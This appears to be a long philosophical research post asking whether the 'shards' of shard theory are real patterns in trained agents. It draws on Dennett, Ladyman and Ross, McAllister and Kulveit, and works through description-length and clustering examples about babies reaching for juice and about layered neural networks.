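Suppose Jones is wrong 25 per cent of the time and both bet a pound at even odds. Jones gains 50 pence per bet on average, and Brown gains 90. Jones makes more money if he can place two bets in the time Brown needs for one. Description length may rank them differently. For 900 dots, listing Jones's errors takes about 730 bits and listing Brown's takes about 258, so Brown's total description is shorter unless his rule takes at least 472 bits more to state. Both patterns are real by Dennett's test. Brown's includes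 more of the order in the data, so the two men do not contradict each other.

In Dennett's second story, Brown and Jones each attribute beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their interpretations are similar overall but lead to different predictions in some cases, including whether she will kill herself. When they disagree, each man is sometimes right, and each puts his failures down to noise. Dennett argues that there may then be no further fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. Looking at her brain just before she acts would show what she was about to do, but both men knew that their methods would sometimes fail, so one wrong prediction doesn't refute either interpretation.

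Imagine that Brown and Jones each make 100 predictions. They agree and are right on 80, agree and are wrong on 6, and disagree on the other 14, with each right on 7. Each is right 87 per cent of the time. But if Brown's 7 are all about food and Jones's 7 are all about money, anyone who notices can combine their methods and be right 94 per cent of the time. Dennett's conclusion holds only if their successes in these disagreements follow no pattern that either man could use to improve. He argues that this could happen and persist, but he gives no actual pair of interpretations that meets the condition.

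The philosopher Donald Davidson compared two good interpretations of a person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett objected that the two scales never give conflicting reports of the weather, whereas Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella will do.

Disputes about shards could be of either sort. One researcher might say a toddler has a single shard for sweet drinks with two settings, while another might say the toddler has two shards. If both accounts yield exactly the same predictions, the researchers have only chosen different notations. If the predictions differ, evidence may favour one account. Dennett's claim applies only if the predictions differ and the two accounts remain equally successful at prediction however much evidence comes in.

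### Is this instrumentalism?

Critics have long suspected Dennett of being an instrumentalist, someone who treats a theory as a tool for prediction and does not ask whether the things it mentions exist. The philosopher Jerry Fodor joked that with instrumentalism "you get all the goodness and suffer none of the pain". *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation* (Champagne, 2013) quotes this remark in discussing Dennett's view. Dennett declined to say whether his position was instrumentalism or realism, and thought the position clearer than either label.

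Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is an abstract point, but physicists can calculate with it. Dennett also defined his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he had ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but nobody has any use for it. Distinguishing the two points by their usefulness sounds like instrumentalism, but Dennett does not think people can make a pattern useful by agreeing that it is. Astrologers have a detailed system of patterns and many followers, yet Dennett remarks that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them.

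Patterns can also support claims about causes. Dennett imagines a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window in New York and the same sign in Tokyo. The New York sign will draw a bigger crowd because more people there understand it. Changing what the sign means to passers-by changes the crowd far more reliably than changing the colour of the letters does. Dennett claims more than an instrumentalist needs to when he says that someone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a cause, because varying one thing makes a difference to another.

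Fodor went further and held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. On this view, behaviour is like a noisy frame, and the brain is like the program that produced it, in which the bars are perfect. A realist about shard boundaries likewise requires the boundaries seen in a network's behaviour to exist more cleanly in its internal structure.

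Dennett replied with a second set of frames. He scattered black dots most thickly around five centres, so that black faded gradually into white. Then he repeatedly took vertical groups of three dots and turned each group the colour of its majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, though he hadn't started with any. Close inspection can distinguish these frames from the first set because their edges are more often one dot out of place. Dennett argued that it can still be reasonable to ignore the difference and describe both sets as bar code.

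Similarly, an account that divides an agent into sharply separated shards might predict the agent's choices well even if its network contains only gradual differences. But the account would then be a poor guide for an engineer who wanted to delete one shard without damaging its neighbours, because the engineer would need to know what happens at the edges.

Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs altogether, criticized Dennett from a different position. Champagne illustrates the dispute with a text message. To report what a friend is doing, you could list the position and velocity of every particle in her body, or write that she is sitting in the kitchen. The short message omits so much that nobody could recover the particle data from it. On Champagne's reading, Churchland ultimately wants the complete account and regards the lost detail as a defect.

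Champagne defends Dennett by pointing out that every science accepts such losses. Astronomers use Newton's laws, which compress an endless list of planetary positions and ignore many details. If compression disqualified beliefs, it would also disqualify planetary orbits.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects shards merely because they leave out most of what a network does, but it doesn't show that shards are a good compression. Churchland could still hope for a neural theory that predicts more than talk of beliefs does and is nearly as easy to use. Dennett accepted that this might happen and invited those who expected it to discuss the odds. Researchers who study circuits directly might likewise find a theory that predicts more than talk of shards does and is nearly as easy to use.

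### Are patterns too cheap?

If a pattern is real whenever it shortens a description, the world may contain far too many real patterns. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that we cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones, and that if any pattern is real, they all are. The argument begins with the fact that any set of measurements equals any pattern you choose plus a remainder. Oceanographers divide sea level this way. They find a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator, which they attribute to the earth's rotation. They also find hills and valleys that put the sea near Iceland about 150 metres higher than near Sri Lanka, which they attribute to variations in gravity. These local differences are noise to someone who studies the bulge, but they are the pattern that someone who studies tides is looking for.

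McAllister then argues that a short description is a poor sign of a real structure. Suppose a structure in the world causes pattern P, and nothing causes pattern Q. In one experiment, P gives the shorter description of the data. If the other causes change, Q may give the shorter description in the next experiment, even though the structure that causes P is still there. McAllister thinks prediction is no better a sign. If Q fits the first data with 10 per cent noise and later data with 15 per cent, we learn only that we should revise our estimate of the noise.

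The arithmetic is correct, but most of the patterns it allows fail Dennett's test. If you lay a chessboard pattern over a frame of bar code, half the dots will match, and listing the exceptions will take as many bits as the bit map. Once we fix a language for descriptions, fewer than one in 500 of all possible frames has a description at least ten bits shorter than its bit map, because there are too few short descriptions. As for prediction, a gambler who sets his odds for 10 per cent errors and meets 15 will lose money, because he was wrong about the error rate even though he chose the odds.

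McAllister would answer that a choice of odds cannot decide what exists. He requires a criterion independent of anyone's interests, and he has a strong case that Dennett does not supply one. If so, a realist cannot use description length to find the one true set of shards. Someone who holds the real-pattern view never claimed there was one, but the example of P and Q still matters to them. The shard description that best compresses an agent's behaviour in one environment may compress it less well than another description does elsewhere, even though the network is the same, so they have to say which data they mean. Dennett had planned to reply to every chapter of the book that includes McAllister's essay, but he died before it came out, according to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), an interview with Tyler Millhouse, one of the book's editors.

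Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, describe an easier way to manufacture patterns. You can write any random string twice and call the result a dataset. The string then shortens the description of the dataset, so it counts as a real pattern. They propose accepting only data from actual research. Shard researchers would need a stricter rule, since they often design the situations in which they test an agent and could choose ones that favour the division they prefer.

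### Indispensable patterns and short interpretations

In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to limit how many patterns count as real. They kept Dennett's two requirements, that a pattern should support predictions about unobserved cases and give a more efficient description than the bit map. They added that it must be indispensable, meaning that no simpler real pattern makes it redundant. They measure how simple something is by the number of steps a computer needs to produce it from its shortest program. This measure suits the Game of Life, where treating groups of cells as gliders reduces the number of steps.

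Suñé and Martínez, who mostly use length instead of steps, found a gap in this definition. They imagine a 1,200-megabyte dataset made of a random 600-megabyte block written twice. The block is clearly a real pattern in the dataset, and so is the first third of the block. They then attach 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to that third. The resulting 400-megabyte pattern ought to fail, but it passes because it contains information about the dataset, and by the 2007 definition only a simpler pattern that reproduces the entire dataset could make it redundant. Nothing shorter than about 600 megabytes can do that.

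They fix this by comparing patterns directly. A pattern is dispensable if some simpler pattern captures everything it captures about the data. The padded third now fails, because the plain third is simpler and captures just as much. By the same reasoning, a researcher could not add a hundred idle units to a juice-shard and claim to have found another shard. But the whole block and its first third both pass, so the test does not force a choice between a whole and its parts, which matters if shards contain subshards.

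Ladyman and Ross also held that what exists depends on scale. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, gives the example of a gas. Pressure, volume and temperature describe it well, though it may have some 10²³ independently varying quantities. If the same space held only a few particles, there would be no gas, just the particles. Scale is easy to confuse with purpose. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote that a body counts as a particle if its size doesn't matter for the purposes of an investigation, so a planet can be a particle. Ladyman replies that whether this works depends on the world, since no purpose will make classical mechanics a good theory of electrons.

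Ladyman accepts that such patterns have vague edges. The number of tectonic plates depends on how geologists define a plate, but everyone agrees about the major ones. Geologists also have independent evidence for them from rocks, fossils and the magnetism of the sea floor. Ladyman thinks real objects usually show up in several kinds of measurement, and criticises the Game of Life as a model because its gliders show up in only one. For shards, the comparable evidence would be finding the same division into shards in an agent's behaviour, internal activity and record of rewards.

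Millhouse (2021) asks how much work it takes to find a pattern in a physical system. To say that a heap of gliders is playing chess, we need a scheme for reading certain gliders as certain moves. If we allow any scheme, a stone counts as playing chess too. It passes through many slightly different physical states, so we could write a table that pairs the first with White's opening move, the second with Black's reply, and so on. Millhouse requires that a short program be able to carry out the interpretation. The table for the stone fails because it has to list the whole game, while the scheme for the gliders can be far shorter than the games it lets us read.

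According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of Millhouse's argument, the more complicated the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The institute cites a notorious brain scan of a dead salmon as a case where the pattern came from the interpretation. Millhouse's criterion would also count against calling some activity in a network a juice-shard if the researcher needed a new exception each time the agent ignored juice. But it makes being real a matter of degree and doesn't specify how short an interpretation must be. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for a large network but could reverse the result for a small one.

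In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel takes a different approach to the stone. He argues that even if we can describe a thing in countless ways, a description need not be trivial once we have settled on a way of looking at the thing. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask how many there are, the answer could be 52 or 1, depending on whether you mean cards or packs. But this doesn't make counting arbitrary, because if you mean cards and the person says 51, they have miscounted.

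Card players already agree on what a card is, but shard theorists would have to say what counts as one shard before anyone could show that one of them had miscounted.

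## The family-shard and the regress of subshards

Shard theorists hold that shards consist of smaller shards, so they can agree that a shard is present and still disagree about how many there are. In an appendix to their 2022 account of the theory, Pope and Turner write that shards are "just collections of subshards". In their example, one subshard of a family-shard might steer a person towards futures in which the family is happy, while another might influence decisions so that the person's mother is proud. Turner adds, as a personal view, that the family-shard is "just an abstraction" of a mixed set of subshards with similar reinforcement histories.

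The two subshards can conflict. Suppose a woman is offered a job abroad. Taking it would make her mother proud but upset everyone else at home. If we know only that she has a strong family-shard, we can predict that thoughts of home will affect her decision, but not whether she will accept. To predict that, we would have to look at the subshards.

### Subshards that are also shards

A subshard is a component of a shard that is itself active only in certain contexts. The woman's wish to make her mother proud is active when she imagines her mother hearing some news. Years of her mother's smiles and praise produced the wish, and it influences her decisions, so it meets every condition in the definition of a shard. It probably has parts of its own, such as one about exam results and another about remembering to phone.

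Much smaller units also meet the definition of a shard. One of the subshards that Pope and Turner describe in the baby's juice-shard is a rule for making a particular movement whenever the baby predicts that the movement will bring a juice pouch into view. This rule qualifies because juice rewards strengthened it and it affects what the baby does only when the baby makes that prediction.

Philosophers call an argument a regress when each answer to a question raises the same question again. Pope and Turner do not present one, but their definitions supply most of the premises:

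1. A shard is a set of learned computations that influence decisions, become active in certain contexts and were produced by similar past reinforcement events.
2. Many subshards meet all of these conditions.
3. So many subshards are themselves shards, and can have subshards of their own.
4. The definition of a shard does not specify a level at which to count.
5. Nothing else about the agent singles out one level.
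6. So there is no fact, independent of anyone's purposes, about how many shards the agent has.

The second premise is fairly safe. By definition, a subshard is active only in certain contexts, and if similar events produced the whole shard, similar events produced each part of it. A component could fail to be a shard if it affected decisions only in combination with others, which is why the premise covers many subshards but not all.

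Most of the disagreement is over the fifth premise. A realist has to show that something in the agent singles out a level. Someone who holds the real-pattern view can accept the conclusion, but must explain how a count of shards can be right or wrong once an inquirer has a purpose.

A related problem came up in Pope's 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Pope said that shards can help generate ideas about what to do and help judge ideas that have already come to mind. The woman's love for her family, for example, might make her think of ringing home, and might also make her prefer the nearer of two jobs. Filan asked whether each shard can play both roles, or only shards as a group. Pope listed several possible descriptions, including shards that specialise in one role and different versions of the same underlying shard, but said there was no basis for preferring one to another.

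If "one shard with two roles" and "two versions of one shard" lead to the same predictions about the woman's behaviour and brain activity, they differ only in notation, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. A realist could reply that we only lack the evidence to decide between them, and Pope did say that evidence was lacking, but nobody seems to have described an observation that would favour either.

### Where division stops

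Dividing shards into subshards must eventually end in an artificial network, because a finite number of parameters can be grouped in only a finite number of ways. The regress is therefore not an objection about endless division. An army contains divisions, which contain regiments, and so on down to individual soldiers, and nobody doubts that armies exist because they can be divided this way. But the parts at the bottom of a network may not be small shards, just as a soldier is not a small army.

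Single if-then rules, such as "if there is a juice pouch in front of me, grab it", are one natural stopping point, but the number of rules depends on how we write them down. "If there is a pouch on the left or the right, grab it" is logically equivalent to two rules, one for each side, and we could split each of those again for near and far pouches.

The network's structure can limit this splitting. If light from either side feeds into a single pouch signal, and only that signal triggers the grab, then the network does one computation even though we described it with two rules. A realist could count one rule for each feature that the network represents. But this requires a settled list of features, and the features that researchers extract from networks can themselves split into finer ones.

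Rules at this level would still fit the definition of a shard, since they respond to a context, influence decisions and have a history of reward. But if they were the only shards, the juice-shard and the family-shard, which people use to explain the theory, would merely be collections of shards.

Individual parameters are a firmer stopping point, because anyone can count them. Suppose a network computes a score for grabbing by adding 0.6 if it detects a pouch, adding 0.6 if a hand is free, and subtracting 1. It grabs if the score is above zero. With both a pouch and a free hand, the score is 0.2 and the network grabs, but with only one of them the score is −0.4 and it does nothing. The tendency to grab a pouch with a free hand belongs to the three numbers together, not to any one of them.

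Most parameters also have the wrong sort of history. Training adjusts the same parameter after many different rewards, so toys and biscuits may have shaped the weight on the free-hand signal as much as juice did. A few parameters might technically meet the definition. If only juice rewards had ever changed a certain weight, and the unit that feeds it were inactive on most inputs, then the rewards in its history would be similar enough and it would matter only in certain contexts. Calling it a shard would still be pointless, because we could not tell what it contributes to a decision without knowing what the rest of the network does with the result.

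Turner's word "just" suggests a different complaint, that a shard has no reality beyond its parts. This is true in one sense, but harmless, because nobody who believes in the family-shard thinks it is an extra component that would remain if someone removed all the subshards. An army can win a battle even though it wouldn't remain if its soldiers went home.

The complaint is serious only if, after listing the subshards, we have nothing useful to add about the collection, and that will vary from case to case. Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. If several parts that simple can together produce a plan that none of them could produce alone, a description of the whole includes something that separate descriptions of the parts leave out. But if the woman's concern for her family's happiness and her wish for her mother's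 pride are active at different times, grow and fade independently, and never combine in a plan, the term "family-shard" adds little to a list of the two.

### When a level pays

The real-pattern view offers a reply to the regress that does not require a privileged level. It holds that a level counts as real when the error prevented by describing the agent at that level outweighs the effort of stating the description. Several levels can meet this condition at once, much as Ladyman and Ross hold that what exists depends on scale, though some available levels may not meet it.

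On AXRP, Pope gave an example of a description that is exact but unhelpful. Researchers can replace a neural network with a procedure that searches for the output with the lowest score on an explicit formula, and they can choose the formula so that the outputs are identical to the network's. But someone reading the formula would learn no more about what the network prefers than they would from the network's weights. Pope was arguing against the idea that a utility function, a single fixed scale of how good outcomes are, is the right way to describe human values. The example also counts against the view that all accurate descriptions of an agent are equally good.

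Dividing by context does help with prediction in another case from the interview. Some people who are trying to get fit hide the Oreos from themselves. A person who placed fixed values on biscuits and fitness would weigh them up and have no reason to hide anything. Pope's explanation is that seeing an Oreo activates influences that are otherwise idle, and that the influences active during calmer planning favour keeping the packet out of view. An observer has to distinguish these two sets of influences to predict the hiding. This is an everyday observation, not an experiment, and other theories of self-control also predict it, so it is better evidence for dividing people's motives by context than for shard theory in particular.

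A division between shards can help predict one person's choices but not another's. Pope suggested that choosing food and reflecting on philosophy involve different populations of shards, and that abstract questions about what sort of person to be rarely affect what people eat. Filan, a vegan, replied that such questions do affect Filan's choices from a menu. For most diners, it may be reasonable to describe taste and principle separately, but a prediction of Filan's lunch that ignored principle could wrongly include meat.

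### Three juice pouches

An invented example shows how much a level adds to the length of a message and how much it saves. A baby reaches for juice in 90 per cent of cases when the juice is on the table, 80 per cent when it is in a parent's hand and 40 per cent when it is under a cloth. Researchers observe 100 cases in each of these three contexts. They want to send the 300 outcomes, each "reached" or "did not reach", to someone who already knows the context of every case.

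They could send one bit per outcome, which takes 300 bits and uses no pattern, or they could state a rate of reaching and use it to shorten the rest of the message. For simplicity, they treat contexts as belonging to the same shard or subshard when a single rate covers them. If a group of n cases has a reaching rate p, the outcomes take n × H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy from the noisy bar code example.

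They also need extra bits to state each rate. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives the usual length for each number fitted to the data as half the logarithm of the number of observations, plus a constant, with the logarithm in base 2 when length is measured in bits. The half arises because n observations fix a rate only to within roughly 1/√n, so it is enough to choose among about √n possible rates, which takes half of log₂ n bits. For 100 observations, that means ten possible rates and 3.3 bits.

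With one shard for all three contexts, the overall rate is 70 per cent. The outcomes take 264.4 bits and the rate takes 4.1, for a total of 268.5. With two subshards, one for visible juice and one for hidden juice, the rates are 85 and 40 per cent. The outcomes take 219.1 bits and the rates take 7.1, for a total of 226.2. With three subshards, the outcomes take 216.2 bits and the rates take 10.0, for the same total of 226.2. The table gives these totals and those for smaller and larger samples with the same rates.

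| Description | 10 cases per context | 100 cases per context | 1,000 cases per context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 30.0 | 300.0 | 3,000 |
| One shard | 28.9 | 268.5 | 2,650 |
| Two subshards | 25.7 | 226.2 | 2,201 |
| Three subshards | 26.6 | 226.2 | 2,177 |

The researchers must also say which description they are using. There are six options, the five ways to group three contexts and "no pattern", so this takes 2.6 bits. The table leaves out these bits because they are the same for every description and don't affect the comparison.

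Some ways of dividing the baby's behaviour are worse than others. Suppose another researcher also uses two subshards, but groups the table with the cloth and leaves the parent's hand on its own. With 100 cases per context, this division takes 266 bits, which is 40 more than grouping the visible pouches together and only slightly fewer than using no division. Both researchers have the same data, aim and number of subshards, but the one who needs 40 more bits has made a mistake. Conventionalists, who hold that neither division can be mistaken, have no good explanation for the difference.

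The realist has to deal with the tie between two subshards and three at 100 cases per context. Before rounding, the totals favour three by about a twentieth of a bit, but the rule for how many bits each rate adds is correct only up to a constant, so a gap that small means nothing. Grünwald and Roos also give an exact formula for the number of bits needed to fit a yes-or-no rate. It gives 3.7 bits instead of 3.3 for 100 cases, and 4.2 instead of 3.8 for 200. With these values, two subshards take 227.0 bits and three take 227.4, so two is now narrowly ahead. The order of the descriptions in the other two columns stays the same.

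The best description also changes with the size of the sample. Giving the table and the hand separate rates saves 0.029 bits for every two cases, one from each context. This saving grows in proportion to the number of cases, while the extra bits needed to state the third rate grow much more slowly. With 10 cases per context, the third rate saves 0.3 bits but takes 1.2 to state, so it isn't worth stating. With 100, it saves 2.9 and takes 2.8, which is about even. With 1,000, it saves 29 and takes 4.5, so it is clearly worth stating.

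The most valuable division may be elsewhere. The baby reaches in 40 of the 100 cases where the cloth hides the juice, which looks like mostly noise. Suppose the researchers then notice that the baby had watched someone hide the juice in 50 of those cases, and that it reached in 38 of these but in only 2 of the other 50. If the receiver also knows which cases were which, using two separate rates shortens the description of the hidden-juice cases from 100.4 bits to 57.5, a saving of 43 bits. Splitting the visible cases in the same sample saves nothing. It can therefore be worth describing some of an agent's behaviour finely and the rest coarsely, rather than using one level for the whole agent.

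The example is too simple in one respect, because behaviors with the same rate don't necessarily share a computation. A single juice-shard might respond strongly to a pouch in view and weakly to a lump under a cloth, while two unrelated mechanisms might happen to produce equal rates. The totals compare only descriptions of what the baby does, so researchers would have to examine the baby's brain to learn which computations are responsible.

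### Evidence and the agent

A realist will object that the baby had the same tendencies whether the researchers watched it 30 times or 3,000 times, yet the best number of subshards went from two to three. Because the number depends on how long we have been watching, it measures our evidence rather than the baby.

Grünwald (2004), an advocate of the method, supports this objection in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. He explains that choosing the shortest description is a strategy for learning from limited data and does not rest on a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. Suppose we use polynomials (formulas such as a + bx + cx²) to describe a quantity that follows an exponential curve with a little noise. As the data accumulate, the method selects polynomials with more terms, which fit the curve more closely. The curve isn't a polynomial,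 so the added terms are no evidence that the curve itself is gaining terms.

The realist is right that the best description at a given time depends on the evidence as well as the baby, but the regularities we are choosing between do not depend on the evidence. The difference between 90 and 80 per cent was there from the start, although it was too small to be worth stating after 30 cases. The much larger difference between visible and hidden juice is still there after 3,000 cases, when two subshards save 799 bits compared with using no pattern. A third saves another 24 bits without weakening the coarser pattern. Grünwald holds that regularities of this kind are present and meaningful whether or not any model under consideration is the true one.

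The totals also bear on cases that the researchers have not yet seen. Compressing data is formally equivalent to a kind of prediction, and Grünwald shows that one can interpret the method as a search for the model that best predicts each new observation from the earlier ones. A coarser division can predict better even when the finer one is closer to the truth. If the baby's real rates for the table and the hand are exactly 90 and 80 per cent, and researchers estimate each rate separately from ten cases, their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) will be about 11 percentage points. If they pool the cases to estimate a single rate, it will be about 9. With 100 cases of each, separate estimates are better, with a typical error of 3.5 points against 5.6. There is therefore a fact about which division better predicts the baby's behaviour from a given amount of evidence,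 and researchers can get it wrong.

How finely people divide shards also depends on how much error they will accept. The researchers in the example wanted the receiver to recover every outcome exactly, so with enough cases, any real difference between contexts, however small, would justify another shard. Someone who accepts rates up to five points out can use 85 per cent for all the visible juice. They still need a separate shard for juice under the cloth, because the overall rate of 70 per cent is 30 points out there. At that tolerance, the number of shards stays at two, however many cases are added.

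A realist could set our limited evidence aside and ask which description would be shortest if the number of cases grew for ever. The answer would depend only on the baby, but shard theorists might not be able to use it. Suppose the baby reaches for juice on the table 91 per cent of the time in the morning and 89 per cent in the afternoon. Giving separate rates for morning and afternoon shortens the description only after about 3,300 cases of each, and smaller differences would need more cases. With unlimited data, the shortest description would distinguish every circumstance that made any difference to the baby, and few of the things it listed would be recognisable as shards.

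The realist would have a much stronger case if dividing contexts further eventually revealed no new differences in behaviour. Suppose the baby reached for juice on the table and juice in the hand at exactly the same rate. Using a separate rate for each would then save no bits in the long run, and with 1,000 cases per context it would add 4.5 bits. However long the researchers watched, they would have no reason to go beyond two subshards. Grünwald regards this kind of convergence as a sanity check on the method. If one of the candidate models generated the data, the method should find it, given enough data. If the number of subshards stopped rising as evidence accumulated, that would be a good reason to think that the agent itself has a preferred level, contrary to the fifth premise of the regress. Researchers are more likely to find out whether trained agents have such levels by studying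 artificial networks than by watching babies, because they can examine and alter a network's parts as well as record its behaviour.

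## A three-layer network divided in different ways

In 2022 the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, a new team at Charles University in Prague, announced that it would study systems with agents at several levels, such as a company and its employees. Quintin Pope responded with the example of a three-layer neural network trained with a basic policy gradient. Most people would call it one agent with three layers. Pope pointed out that we could just as easily call it three agents that pass messages to one another, and that the training would be exactly the same.

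To find how a parameter in the first layer affects the output, the algorithm works backwards through the third and second layers. Whether we call the numbers that pass between layers internal signals or messages between agents, the numbers are the same, and every parameter ends up with the same value. This holds for any way of sorting the parameters into groups that don't overlap, and ten parameters can be sorted in 115,975 ways.

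Some training methods treat layers separately, for example by limiting the size of each layer's update. The division into layers then affects what the network learns, but only because a programmer wrote that division into the algorithm.

### Layers that specialise

Pope then imagined a reward function that rewards only three things: manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. Each layer can handle just one of these tasks, and the algorithm updates only the layer responsible. Rewards for maths or manipulation never change the layer that helps people, so it cannot come to value either. Pope concluded that the network's behaviour would be a consensus among parts with very different values.

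In this extreme case, the training is still the same however we divide the network, but some divisions are more informative. Someone who knows that the layers specialise can predict that if the maths rewards stop, one layer will stop changing and the other two will keep changing. Describing the network as a single agent, or dividing it across the layers, doesn't support that prediction.

Pope added that specialisation in real networks is nowhere near this strict. An invented example shows how the division into layers becomes less useful as specialisation weakens. Researchers record 300 rewards, 100 for each task, and note which layer changed most each time. They then send the list of layers to someone who already knows which task each reward was for. If they ignore specialisation, each entry takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the list takes 475 bits. Now suppose that each task changes its own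 layer most in 80 per cent of cases, and each of the other layers in 10 per cent. Each entry then takes 0.92 bits and the list takes 277. Stating the 80 per cent and matching the tasks to the layers takes about 7 bits, so the researchers still save about 190. If the figure is 40 per cent, with 30 for each of the other layers, the list is only 4 bits shorter than if they ignored specialisation, which is less than the 7 bits needed to describe it.

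So Pope's point about training doesn't imply that all divisions are equally good. The training procedure gives no reason to prefer one division over another, but the structure that the network learns might.

### Dense regions

Pope concluded that a trained network has something like a continuous distribution over possible internal agents with different values, rather than a finite list of separate parts, and that shards are the dense regions of this distribution. A year later, on AXRP, Pope compared shards to "little classifiers" that detect particular situations, which makes them sound more like separate items. The two descriptions are compatible if the boundaries between classifiers can be gradual.

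Pope applied the same idea to values. People who examine their own values often get different answers on different occasions. One day someone might take honesty to mean never lying, and the next day take it to mean never misleading anyone. Pope thinks that looking for a value's one true form is a type error, a request for the wrong sort of thing, like looking for the one true sample that captures a whole bell curve. Someone who assumes that each value has a true form will see the different answers as instability and think they need to find out which was right.

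People can still be wrong about a bell curve's centre and width, which describe it completely even though no single sample does. A realist could therefore accept Pope's picture and say that the distribution itself exists independently of anyone's interests. This would be realism without definite boundaries, unless the distribution determines where one dense region stops and another starts.

Pope also hoped that an AI's values could overlap with a person's without matching them exactly. Another commenter objected that in a space with many dimensions, being slightly off can leave almost no overlap. Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 0.1 apart share 96 per cent of their area. If their centres are 0.1 apart in each of 10,000 dimensions, the total distance is 10, and they share less than a millionth. Pope accepted the difficulty, but thought that matching two sets of separate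 points would nearly always be harder. The objection also matters for identifying shards, because whether two networks share a dense region may depend on how many of their features we compare.

### One peak or two

Anyone who counts dense regions has to decide how finely to look. Suppose the possible internal agents lie along a line, and their density is the sum of two equal bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 3 apart. This density has two peaks, and the dip between them is 36 per cent lower than the peaks. Researchers would have only a limited number of measurements, so they would smooth them by replacing each point with a small bell curve of some width h. Smoothing widens each of the original curves from 1 to √(1 + h²). Two equal bell curves form two peaks only if their centres are more than twice their width apart, so both peaks survive as long as

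3 > 2√(1 + h²),

which means that h must be less than √1.25, or about 1.12. At a smoothing width of 1, the dip is only 1 per cent deep. Past 1.12 there is one peak, and so one shard.

The choice of the smoothing width h matters much less if the curves are far apart. With centres 30 apart, there are two peaks until h reaches about 15, so researchers could disagree widely about smoothing and still count two shards. A realist could propose counting only shards that survive a wide range of smoothing widths. This rule is sensible, but it makes being a separate shard a matter of degree.

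Density also depends on how we measure distance, and *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* explains that it can change even if the underlying probabilities stay the same. Suppose that the possible internal agents differ only in how likely they are to choose juice over milk. Measured by the natural logarithm of the odds, this tendency follows a bell curve centred on even odds, with a standard deviation of 2, so the one dense region consists of agents with no strong preference. Measured by the probability of choosing juice, the same agents bunch around 2 per cent and 98 per cent, and the density in the middle is only about half as high as at the peaks. An observer would therefore report one shard when using log odds, but a juice-shard and a milk-shard when using probabilities.

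Probabilities may be the better scale for predicting choices, because the difference between 98 and 99.9 per cent will seldom matter. Log-odds may be better for estimating how much reward it would take to change the preference, because the policy gradient works by raising and lowering scores.

A realist could look for a measure of distance in the network itself. On AXRP, Pope described an experiment in which researchers trained a network to judge whether points lay inside a circle of radius 1. After training, most small changes to the network's parameters altered the radius of the circle it recognised, instead of creating an exception for a single point. Training had affected which of the network's responses change together, so two responses could count as close if changing the parameters to alter one also tends to alter the other. Pope didn't propose this use of the experiment, and researchers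 would still have to choose which inputs to test and how much to smooth.

Statisticians face the same problem when they sort data into groups. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) gives an example of five bell curves that together form only four peaks, and says that whether to count five clusters depends strongly on the application. Hennig also cites a proof that for any distribution, there are others with many more peaks that no amount of data could distinguish from it. Data could therefore show that an agent has at least two dense regions, but could never rule out further, tiny ones.

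Hennig also lists short distances within a cluster and an unbroken area of high density as two features that people may want, and notes that they can conflict. They can conflict in a long chain of reinforcement events where each event is similar only to the next. If the density doesn't dip anywhere along the chain, the whole chain falls in one dense region, even though its ends are far apart. Someone who wants to represent a whole shard by one typical case needs short distances, so a long chain would suit them badly.

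Hennig doesn't think this makes clustering arbitrary. He thinks researchers should say what they want clusters for and which features those clusters need, so that others can check whether a method produces clusters with those features. This is close to the real-pattern view, although Hennig is more sceptical than Dennett about our access to a reality independent of observers.

### "Agenty" parts

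Jan Kulveit, who leads the Prague group, replied to Pope that shards seemed to be basically what Kulveit had earlier called "agenty subparts". A part is agenty if a "description from intentional stance is a good description, in information theory sense". Kulveit added that this naturally implies fluid boundaries and continuity.

Kulveit's reply comes closer to the real-pattern view than any other remark in the shard literature. It combines Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system by treating it as rational, with a standard for how good the resulting description is. Kulveit did not explain why the boundaries would be fluid. A plausible reason is that adding one more unit to a juice-shard will usually change the length and accuracy of the description only slightly, so many boundaries will be almost equally good. Kulveit also did not mention three parts of the view that are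 found in Dennett: purposes, tolerated error, and the claim that someone who draws a boundary elsewhere could be mistaken.

Kulveit's standard also excludes many things that shard theorists call shards. A baby's reflex to grab a pouch is easier to predict with a simple rule than by treating it as a rational pursuit of juice. The standard fits the later juice-shard, which influences plans, much better.

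In the same reply, Kulveit equated shards with what the neuroscientist Karl Friston calls fixed priors. AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* explains that, on Friston's theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and normally revises predictions that turn out wrong. Evolution has fixed some predictions, such as a normal body temperature, so a person who gets cold has to act to make the prediction true. Such a prior isn't a shard by Pope and Turner's definition, because reward did not produce it. Kulveit's example of a learned expectation is closer to a shard. People come to expect to be wearing something warm outdoors, so they pick up a sweater on the way out.

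In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit still appeals to usefulness, describing an interest in systems where it is "useful to think about both layers as agentic". Kulveit says that AI safety lacks good mathematics for these systems. One requirement for such mathematics is that wholes and parts be the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail, because a contract is not an agent.

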